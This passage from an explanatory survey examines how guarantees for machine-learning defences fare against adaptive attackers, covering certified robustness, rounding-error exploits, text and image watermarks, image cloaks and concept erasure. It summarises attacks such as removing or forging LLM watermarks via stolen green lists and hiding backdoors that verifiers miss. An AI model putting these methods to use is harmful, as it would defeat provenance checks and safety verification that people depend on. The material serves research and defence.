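In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3. Many later systems remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before the classifier votes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trained the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors, which gave higher certified accuracy for $L_2$ changes than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

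*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. These figures are far higher than any above, but their radii are in $L_1$ distance, which adds up the changes to all the values. An $L_1$ budget of 3, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about a quarter of one brightness step. The method also replaces most of the voting with an approximation that treats the network as linear near the image, so its certificates are probably only as good as that approximation.

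Another family of methods needs no noise. If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, then moving the input by a distance $d$ moves its vector of scores by at most $Ld$. When the top score leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, the label can't change within an $L_2$ radius of

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

This takes a single run of the network and involves no sampling error. But the $L$ one can prove for an ordinary network is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful, so designers have to constrain every layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet at an $L_2$ radius of 1, their certified accuracy was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. An image change of that radius, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, alters each colour value by less than one brightness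 step.

Transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, have not been certified even at these radii. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so there is no upper limit on how fast the output can change. Researchers have built modified versions with a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

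### Attacks with changes larger than the radius

An attacker can cause a wrong label without making the certificate false, by making a change that is larger than the certified radius but hard to see. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this in *Breaking certified defenses* with the Shadow Attack. Instead of limiting the total size of the change, the attack penalises changes that are rough, shift the overall colour, or treat red, green and blue differently. The resulting changes are mostly smooth lightening and darkening, which people tend to overlook even when the $L_2$ distance is large.

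The attack also targets the certificate. It adjusts the image until the classifier gives hundreds of noisy copies the same wrong label, which puts the image deep inside the wrong class. The smoothed classifier then issues a certificate for the wrong answer, which Ghiasi and colleagues call a "spoofed" certificate. In one case the classifier labelled a black swan a hook and certified the label with a large radius. The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image on which the classifier had not abstained.

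On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$, the attack images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. Anyone who took a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy label would therefore have trusted the attack images more. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but their ImageNet results only partly support it. At $\sigma=0.5$, the mean radius there was 0.38 for attack images and 0.61 for natural ones. A stronger ImageNet attack may have been possible, because they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels to save computation.

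This doesn't break the proof, which never covered changes of that size. Each spoofed certificate is true, because every image within the stated radius of the attack image gets the same wrong label. Brau and colleagues note more generally that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certifying correctness would require having the right answer when the model runs, and they write that no current approach comes close to supplying it.

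Certificates can even help an attacker, who can skip searching inside the certified radius. An attack described in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used them this way and found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks did. Its median change was over 10% smaller.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. In single precision, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes out as 0. A network's calculation contains millions of steps that can introduce rounding errors, so the program that runs can differ from the function in the proof.

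Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this against a complete verifier. They dimmed a natural image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and then adjusted the pixels by about one part in five million until rounding error altered the label. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five common ways of running the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an adversarial image that the verifier had ruled out. These were breaks, because the verifier's claim was false for the program as it actually ran.

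Dimming the images helped, because it put them right at the edge of what the verifier would accept. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered images and models. For an MNIST network, they succeeded on up to 15% of images when they measured the size of the change with ordinary software, which also rounds. When they required the true size to be within the radius, fewer attacks succeeded, but some still did. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data. Some of their attacks still worked with a margin of 0.1.

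Randomized smoothing has the same weakness. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, wrote a one-line classifier that takes a brightness value $x$, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals $x$. In exact arithmetic it always does. On a computer, the check succeeded for essentially all noisy copies of 210/255 but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With $\sigma=0.5$, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at 0, which is 0.82 away.

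A classifier like that has to be built on purpose. Voráček and Hein built one that got perfect certificates at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They suggest that a dishonest company could use this trick to pass a safety inspection on a known test set, much as carmakers cheated on diesel emissions tests.

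Later work supports the view that rounding matters mainly when the attacker supplies the model. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii, a search among images with ordinary whole-number brightness levels found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

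Murray then gave the attacker control of the network's parameters. The attacker added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a computer the huge numbers cause rounding errors. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.141, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

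In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid backdoors in networks that switch on only when a computer adds numbers in a certain order or at a certain precision. Every verifier they tested missed the backdoors, because each one analysed the ideal network instead of the deployed one. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger and checks it with such a verifier could therefore still end up with a backdoored model.

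### Channels missing from the specification

A proof can also be correct about the program and the arithmetic but leave out a way for information to escape. A well-known example from outside machine learning is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024), seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, which its developers verified with 200,000 lines of proof. Among other things, they proved that one program cannot read another's secrets unless the system's policy allows it.

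A few years later, researchers discovered the Spectre flaw in common processors. To save time, these processors predict which steps a program will take next and start running them before the prediction is confirmed. If those steps depend on a secret, they leave small differences in timing, which an attacker can measure to work out the secret.

seL4's confidentiality guarantee never covered timing, so Böhme goes too far in presenting Spectre as a violation of it. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the verification "has no concept of time", and *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) notes that the proofs explicitly exclude timing channels. By the definition used for AI defences, Spectre did not break the claim. But a customer who heard only that seL4 was "proved confidential" would have had no reason to expect the leak. Researchers have since set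 out to prove that timing channels can also be closed, assuming the hardware meets a stated contract.

Randomized smoothing has a smaller gap of this kind. Its certificate covers the label that would win the full vote. To save time, a working system may classify only a hundred noisy copies of the input and decline to answer if the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force it to decline with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, so an attacker who only wants to stop the classifier from answering can succeed without contradicting the proof.

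### The case for proofs

Certificates have held up better than most defences supported only by tests. A stronger attack greatly lowered PixelDefend's figure, and another could still lower the one for adversarial training. No future attack can lower the 49% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported on ImageNet in 2019, unless rounding errors or unlucky samples made that figure too high.

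Because a proof states its assumptions exactly, critics can also trace a failure to a particular assumption and sometimes fix it. Voráček and Hein modified randomized smoothing to account for rounding. Their version takes almost no extra time for ordinary images, and it gave nearly the same radii as the original on the classifiers they tested. Murray's repair calculates how far rounding could move the network's scores and requires a margin large enough to allow for it. It rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it reduced certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks. Böhme recommends this cycle of counterexample and repair for security in general.

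The choice of the certified set is harder to fix. Defenders want to cover every change that a person wouldn't notice, but nobody has a formula for that, so they use a distance such as $L_2$. The Shadow Attack showed that an image can be far from the original by this measure and still look almost the same. A radius large enough to include such images would also include changes that alter what the picture shows, and the classifier should change its answer for those.

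## Watermarks and image cloaks, and attackers who can rewrite the content

Threat models for attacks on image classifiers usually require the attacker to keep the picture close to the original. Someone removing a watermark has no such limit. A watermark is a hidden signal that the operator of an AI system puts into its text or images so that a detector can later recognise them as machine-made. A student hiding an essay's origin can reword every sentence, as long as the result is good enough to hand in. Image cloaks, which are small changes that protect a picture from facial recognition or style imitation, have a similar weakness, because anyone who downloads the picture can redraw it.

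### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a text watermark that many later designs build on. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The watermark changes these scores slightly:

1. A hash function turns the previous token into a number, which starts a random-number generator.
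2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The model adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token and then picks the next token as usual.
4. The new token produces new lists, and the process repeats.

The model now picks a green word more often when several words would fit, but the bonus rarely changes the choice when only one does, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Readers notice nothing odd because the lists change at every step.

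The detector needs the hash function and the generator, but not the language model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, $G$, among all $T$ tokens. People who don't know the lists will hit green about a share $\gamma$ of the time, so the detector calculates how far the count lies above that, in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

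In a text of 200 tokens with $\gamma=0.5$, a human author would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the marked text has 140, then $z\approx 5.7$ and the detector flags it. If a paraphrase leaves only 115, then $z\approx 2.1$, a score that about one human text in 60 would match or exceed. The operator could catch the paraphrase by lowering the threshold to 2, but the detector would then wrongly flag about one human text in 44.

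In tests with a small language model, the detector caught 98.4% of about 500 watermarked 200-token passages and flagged no human text. Most of the passages it missed had predictable wording, such as near-copies of text the model had memorised.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also calculated how much editing the mark could withstand. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, and the attacker knows the lists. Each changed token can turn itself and the next token red, so 200 changes leave at least 600 green tokens and a $z$ of 6.3. An attacker who doesn't know the lists would produce only about 200 red tokens with 200 changes, which leaves $z$ near 19. They concluded that an attacker must change roughly a quarter of the tokens or more to remove the mark from a long text. When they had a smaller model replace words in marked passages, replacing 10% hardly affected detection. Replacing 30% did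 affect it, but also tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the wording looks to a language model.

These results assume that the attacker's other language models are much weaker than the watermarked one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reasoned that someone with an equally good unwatermarked model would have no need for the watermarked one. They also excluded paraphrasing by hand from their threat model because it takes so much work. A student who rewords an essay by hand therefore doesn't break their claim, even though a school that relies on the detector would care mainly about that kind of evasion.

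### Removing a mark and forging one

An attacker may want to forge a mark instead of removing one, so that the detector attributes a text to a model that didn't write it. Forgery can make a company look responsible for hateful or dangerous text, or incriminate a customer if the mark encodes that customer's identity. *DITTO* (2025) notes that earlier research concentrated on removing marks and working out their hidden rules, and often treated forgery as a by-product.

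Designers believed they had to trade resistance to forgery against resistance to removal. If the lists depend on several previous tokens, a forger has more lists to learn, but changing one word also scrambles the lists for several words after it, which makes the watermark easier to remove. A later variant, SelfHash, uses three previous tokens and the candidate token itself. It seemed to resist both forgery and removal well, and its inventors recommended it.

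*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that a single attack can be used both to forge a watermark and to remove it. The attacker knows the scheme but not its secret key, and can send ordinary prompts to the watermarked model but cannot use the detector. The attacker collects 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and compares them with text from an unwatermarked model. Tokens that appear unusually often in a given context are probably green there, meaning that the watermark favours them. The attacker can then forge the watermark with an open model that favours those tokens, or remove it with a paraphrasing program that avoids them.

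Over 80% of the texts forged against SelfHash both passed as marked and read well enough for GPT-4 to accept them, with the detector set to allow one false alarm in 1,000. On long texts, the paraphrasing program alone removed the mark in at most 3% of cases, but with the stolen rules it succeeded in 76% to 90%, depending on the model and the kind of text. Forgery worked just as well on harmful text. One marked model refused every harmful request in the test, yet the attacker produced acceptable harmful answers bearing its mark 87% of the time.

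Kirchenbauer and colleagues foresaw that an attacker could learn the lists by counting which tokens follow which. They estimated that recovering every list takes $|V|^{1+h}$ tokens, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $h$ is the number of previous tokens that determine a list. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for $h=1$ and about six billion billion for $h=3$. Jovanović and colleagues collected at most 24 million tokens. The estimate assumed that an attacker needs the complete lists, but an attacker needs only enough of them to push the count past the threshold.

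Whether the removal result counts as a break depends on how you read the earlier claim. Researchers had tested SelfHash against paraphrasers that knew nothing about the lists, and nobody had said whether an attacker might query the model first. The forgery result is a clearer break for Unigram, a scheme with one fixed green list. According to Jovanović and colleagues, Unigram's inventors had supposed that forgery was not a significant threat. The attack forged Unigram's mark about 80% of the time.

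Later studies more often test both removal and forgery. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) measures each for an attacker who has learned the watermark's rules from 10,000 marked texts. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024), which applies randomized smoothing to the detector, also tests them separately. *SemBind* (2026) describes attackers who know an image watermarking scheme but not its key, and who need as little as one marked picture to put a company's mark on their own pictures. It proposes tying the mark to what the picture shows, so that a mark copied onto different content no longer matches.

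### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text or image. The theorem holds even if the detector is secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the operator uses.

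The attacker must be able to find the quality score $Q(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, of any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes, each with at least an $\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$ chance of not lowering the quality, and a long series of such changes must be able to lead from any good answer to any other. For an essay, the attacker could blank out phrases, have a small language model fill them in, and grade the result with a second program.

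The attack is a random walk through the set of good answers. It starts at the marked answer, makes a small random change, keeps the new version if it is at least as good as the original, and otherwise tries another change. After enough steps the position hardly depends on the starting point, much as a well-shuffled pack of cards keeps no trace of its first order. The secret key had no influence on the random changes, so the final answer is almost independent of the key as well. A usable detector rarely flags text that has nothing to do with its key, since otherwise it would constantly accuse human writers. If $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ is the detector's false-alarm rate and $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the walk still is from a perfect shuffle, the attack succeeds with a probability of at least

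$$(1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\epsilon_{\text{dist}}).$$

The attacker needs a number of changes proportional to $t/\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$, where $t$ is the number of successful steps needed for a good shuffle. The simplest form of the theorem guarantees only about half this success rate, because it assumes that the walk works from answers of at least median quality. A stronger assumption about answers below the median brings the guaranteed rate close to $1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

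The proof assumes that the set of good answers is connected, which may not be true for every prompt. The walk can't go anywhere if a prompt has only one right answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. But the operator can't watermark that answer either, because watermarking requires many good answers to choose from. The assumption that the walk shuffles efficiently is easier to doubt, since the proof doesn't establish how many steps a real essay needs. If it took millions, the watermark would be safe in practice, so the case against real watermarks also depends on experiments.

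Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news passages written by Llama 2, an open language model. The average $z$ fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third scheme. GPT-4 rated the attacked texts slightly below the originals, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. These averages cover only texts on which the attack succeeded, so they may overstate how well it works. When the small model that made the changes wrote passages on its own, GPT-4 rated Llama 2's version much better in all 40 comparisons. This suggests that an attacker with only weaker models need not accept much worse text.

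The walk doesn't preserve the exact meaning. In a published example, it replaced one of the five reasons an answer gave for Tesla's high value. That won't matter to a student who needs any decent essay, but it might matter to someone who wants to pass on a particular text or picture.

The theorem doesn't rule out claims about weak watermarks, which resist only a stated set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. A weak watermark can still help developers keep machine-made text out of training data, and it makes cheating less convenient. The theorem also doesn't cover forgery.

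Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expect better models to help attackers more than defenders. In their thought experiment, an attacker asks a model for a good essay that also meets an arbitrary numerical condition, so strict that only one good essay satisfies it. A model that could follow this instruction would have to produce that essay, which leaves no room for a watermark. Models could not do this kind of arithmetic in November 2023, so the argument was about where progress was heading rather than a practical attack.

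### Image watermarks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for pictures in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023). Their attack adds noise to a picture to destroy the hidden signal, then uses an image generator to rebuild the picture. It removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks made by a scheme called RivaGAN, while older attacks removed at most 3%. Their proof covers watermarks that are added to a finished picture and change it only by a limited amount. Designers could get around the proof with semantic watermarks, such as Tree-Ring, which influence a picture's layout while it is being generated.

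In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2024) attacked both kinds without access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme. Their method disturbs an image's spatial frequencies (its patterns of coarse and fine detail), because a mark that survives ordinary editing has to be stored there. They report that the detection rate of even the most resistant semantic mark fell to 43%, and they call such marks useless, which is too strong for some purposes. A platform that still catches 43% of attacked images and nearly all unattacked ones has a working filter against careless users, but little protection against someone who can make many versions of a fake and needs only one to get through.

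The winning team in the "Erasing the Invisible" contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, removed about 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images.

Much of UnMarker's success against Tree-Ring may come from cropping the picture, which is an optional step in the attack. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that one version of the attack reduced detection to 18% with cropping but left it at 96% without. They suspect that the mark is concentrated near the picture's edges.

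Google DeepMind has claimed less than strong robustness for its watermark, SynthID. When it introduced SynthID for images in 2023, it said the mark stays detectable after filters, colour changes and JPEG compression, but is not foolproof against extreme manipulation. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, UnMarker removed the watermark from more than half of the images tested, which included some marked with SynthID. It is hard to say whether this refutes the claim. UnMarker isn't one of the listed edits, but its changes are supposed to be invisible, so few people would call them extreme.

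By 2026 an attacker no longer needed a purpose-built method. Pleimling and colleagues asked general image-editing models to clean up protected pictures, without giving them any information about the protection. The table shows how often the detector still found the watermark after FLUX, a freely available model, had processed the picture.

| Mark | Where the operator or owner puts it | Nominal false-alarm rate | Detection before | Detection after |
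|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRC | In the generation process | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring | In the generation process | 1 in 100 | 100% | 79% |
| VINE | On the finished picture | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 88% |
| SIREN | On pictures that others may use for training | 1 in a billion | 100% | 1.6% |

SIREN differs from the others because its detector looks for traces in the output of a model trained on the marked pictures. For PRC, Pleimling and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a commercial model, a sample of the pictures from which FLUX had failed to remove the watermark. They estimated that using both models would leave the watermark detectable in only 6% of pictures. For each scheme, they report the result from the best of eight prompts, so a casual user would probably do somewhat worse.

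VINE looks like the most robust of the four in this table. It was designed to withstand image editing and regeneration, so it puts the signal into broad, smooth patterns, which editing models tend to preserve. It did resist the sophisticated attack it was designed for, but Pleimling and colleagues noticed that the patterns had ended up along the borders of the picture. When they cropped 0.7% of the picture and enlarged the rest to the original size, which any phone can do, detection fell from 100% to 6.6%.

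Designers often want a watermark to be undetectable without the key, but recent work also challenges this property. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) removes a watermark by adding a second one on top. To choose a suitable second mark, the attacker must first identify the existing scheme, and a fairly simple classifier identified eight schemes from the image alone. Attackers can therefore adapt to a scheme even if the operator never names it.

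Testing has become more systematic. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) sorts its tests by whether the attacker has full access to the detector, can only get yes-or-no answers from it, or applies ordinary image processing without using it. Other designers respond to one published attack at a time. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) claims robustness against UnMarker in its title. That robustness would be useful, but it is little evidence that the watermark will survive the next attack. The difference between these approaches matters outside research too, since the EU's AI Act calls for marks on machine-made content.

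### Cloaks and the problem of timing

A cloak is an adversarial example made by the owner of a picture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, describe the aim in two conditions. The owner publishes a changed picture $\tilde{x}$ in place of the original $x$, such that

$$d(x,\tilde{x})\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad F(g(\tilde{x}))\neq y.$$

The first condition keeps the change too small to bother a human viewer. In the second, $g$ is whatever processing someone applies to the downloaded picture, $F$ is the software they run on it, and $y$ is the result they want, such as the name of the person shown.

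The owner has to choose $\tilde{x}$ before publication, while the attacker chooses $g$ and $F$ afterwards and can use models that didn't exist when the owner made the cloak. The maker of a broken image classifier can train a new one, but a photograph's owner can't improve the cloak on a copy that somebody has already saved. Testing a cloak only against current software therefore supports only a claim about current software. Zhang, Chen and colleagues find that most such protections have been tested only against fixed or weakly adaptive attackers.

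Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, cloaks portraits so that a facial-recognition system trained on them learns the wrong features. Its makers reported at least 95% protection, and complete success against the commercial services they tried. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues showed two ways around it in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Since the cloaking tool is public, the operator of a recognition system can use it to cloak other photographs and train a model to recognize faces despite the changes. An operator who has never heard of Fawkes can wait until ordinary progress in computer vision produces a model that the old cloaks don't fool, then run it on photographs collected years earlier.

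Cloaks against photo editing can fail even without a deliberate attack, because people share photographs of 10 megapixels or more and editing programs shrink them before doing anything else. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a cloak's energy is spread evenly over coarse and fine detail, shrinking the picture's width and height by a factor $s$ leaves only $1/s^2$ of it. A 12-megapixel photograph may shrink by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1, depending on the editor, which leaves between 35% and 2% of the cloak's energy.

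Earlier designers had computed the cloak for one size or for the average over many sizes. Guo and colleagues optimise it for the size at which it currently works worst:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \min_{s}\ D_s(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the cloak and $D_s$ measures how much it disturbs the editor's internal representation of the photograph at scale $s$. On two recent editors, the cloak's weakest result was 2.3 to 2.4 times as strong as the best earlier method's. This solves the problem of unknown size, but unknown software remains a problem because the owner needs access to the part of the editor that reads the image. Many current editors use publicly available versions of that part, but future ones may not.

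General image models can also defeat cloaks against deepfakes. UnGANable, from 2023, alters a portrait so that a certain type of image generator cannot reproduce the face and then manipulate it. Pleimling and colleagues started with portraits on which this protection had worked completely. After a freely available model cleaned the portraits, the generator reproduced 78% of the faces well enough to match the person. Plain blurring, which the UnGANable paper had also tested, achieved 63%. Pleimling and colleagues then adapted the cloak by including a cleaning model in its calculation. The new cloak still failed on 83% of 17 portraits whose protection the attack had removed. The sample is tiny, and better optimisation might strengthen the cloak, but the same idea also failed for SIREN.

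Artists use cloaks to prevent style imitation, in which someone trains an image generator on a few of their works to produce new pictures in the same style. The best-known tools are Mist and Glaze, which comes from the same Chicago group as Fawkes. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) shows that simple methods, such as adding noise and running a standard upscaler, can defeat both. LightShed (2025) is a more elaborate attack. Because the cloaking tools are public, an attacker can cloak any number of pictures, train a network to recognise what the tool adds, and subtract it.

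Pleimling and colleagues compared their approach, cleaning with FLUX, with an earlier specialised attack on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. When a generator trained on the protected paintings, a classifier ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for 1.3% of the generator's pictures. Removing the cloak with the specialised attack raised this to 48%, and cleaning with FLUX raised it to 75%.

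They also compared LightShed with GPT-4o by asking people to judge generated pictures of cats, and the participants strongly preferred the GPT-4o versions. But the participants did not reliably rate pictures generated from untouched Mist-protected images as worse than those generated from unprotected images. Their preference is therefore better evidence of which tool makes attractive pictures than of which one removes Mist.

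The Glaze team has answered such attacks by updating the tool and limiting its claim. It released a new version in 2024 in response to Hönig and colleagues. On its website, the team says that Glaze is not a permanent solution and that a future method could leave previously protected art exposed. In 2025 Shawn Shan, who led Glaze's development, defended such tools as a deterrent that should make AI companies more willing to deal with artists.

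Cloaking is a reasonable defence against mass collection. A company that gathers billions of pictures would have to find or clean the cloaked ones, and it might prefer to license the pictures or leave them out. But someone who wants to imitate a single artist needs perhaps twenty pictures, and cleaning those takes little money or skill. The artist can apply a new version of Glaze to later paintings, but not to the copies the imitator has already downloaded.

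## Concept erasure and unlearning, and attackers who can retrain the model

A developer who publishes a language model for anyone to download can't improve the protection on copies that others have already saved. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it, which means changing its parameters (its "weights") by showing it more examples. Training such an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much, because the model keeps the knowledge and a little retraining can bring it out. Some researchers therefore try to remove the knowledge itself. Concept erasure aims to remove a single concept, such as gender or a painter's style. Unlearning aims to remove a given piece of knowledge or ability from a trained model.

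A model that has lost a fact and a model that merely withholds it can give the same answers, so ordinary questions can't tell them apart. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference using facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the parameters after normal training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

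$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

which means that the unlearned parameters carry no information about the answer. If the organization had started in 1949 instead, they would look no different, apart from random variation. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so researchers attack the model and see whether the knowledge comes back. If it does, and the attack didn't supply it, the method had only suppressed it. If it doesn't, the attack may simply have been too weak.

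### Gender in word embeddings

Researchers met this problem several years before chatbots became popular. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Embeddings learned from news articles also absorb stereotypes. One well-known set completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the gender bias of a word $w$ by its projection on the difference between "he" and "she":

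$$\vec{w}\cdot(\overrightarrow{he}-\overrightarrow{she})$$

They then removed the component along such a gender direction from the embedding of every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". GN-GloVe, a 2018 method, instead trained new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single number, which users can delete.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender information remained after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half in each direction, and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two groups without gender labels. After the 2016 method, the groups matched the words' original bias in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before it. For GN-GloVe, the figure was 85.6%. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words and tested on 4,000 others predicted the direction of the original bias with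 88.9% accuracy for the 2016 method and 96.5% for GN-GloVe. All these words had a strong original bias, so the figures would probably be lower for a typical word.

Both methods succeeded by their own measure. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. A program that screens job applications could learn to use that pattern without anyone intending to defeat the debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg therefore objected mainly to the definition of bias, which covered only one sign of it.

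### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, made a narrower claim and proved it. They considered linear predictors, which add up the numbers in an embedding $X$ with fixed weights to guess a label $Z$, such as a person's gender. Their theorem shows that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average embedding:

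$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every group } i.$$

"Better" here means a lower average penalty, for any penalty that is a convex function of the prediction, including the usual ones for training classifiers. One half of the proof is short. With a convex penalty, a linear predictor's average penalty on a group is at least its penalty on the group's average embedding. If all the groups have the same average embedding, the predictor can do no better than if every input were equal to that average, in which case a constant guess would do just as well.

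LEACE, the method, makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies that BERT, an older language model, had turned into embeddings. After the edit, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE also reduced the typical gap between the rates at which the profession classifier recognised men and women in the same job, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose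 to 0.158, so ordinary retraining undid about two thirds of the improvement.

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns averages over everyone. Male and female nurses can have different average embeddings if opposite differences in other professions cancel out the gap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts LEACE's guarantee with a stricter condition that must hold within each category of the task, such as each profession.

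The same paper points out that a linear score can still rank people by group after LEACE. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0, while 90% of group B scores 1 and the other 10% scores −9. Both groups average 0, so the theorem's condition holds. But a random member of B outscores a member of A 90% of the time, and a cut-off at 0.5 would sort most people correctly. Someone who reads only that LEACE stops "all linear classifiers" could easily miss this.

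The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, such as the one Gonen and Goldberg trained. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can protect against all nonlinear classifiers without ruining the data, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. For example, the data could contain the concept in encrypted form, and removing it is probably at least as hard as finding it. Gonen and Goldberg's tests undermined the claims made for earlier methods, but these limits haven't undermined the claims made for LEACE, because Belrose and colleagues stated them from the start.

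### Erased concepts in image generators

The makers of erasure methods for image generators claimed much more. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) reports that the inventors of one method, Erased Stable Diffusion, promised to remove concepts permanently from the weights and described the result as hard to circumvent. Pham and colleagues tested it and six other methods on Stable Diffusion, a freely available generator. Two of the seven, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer the generator away from a concept as it produces an image, without changing its weights.

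Their attacker has a copy of the erased model, knows the erasure method and can find example pictures of the erased concept, but may not change the weights. They excluded retraining because it would make the attack trivial. Instead, the attacker looks for an artificial "word" that makes the model produce the erased concept. This "word" is a list of numbers in the same form the model uses for real words.

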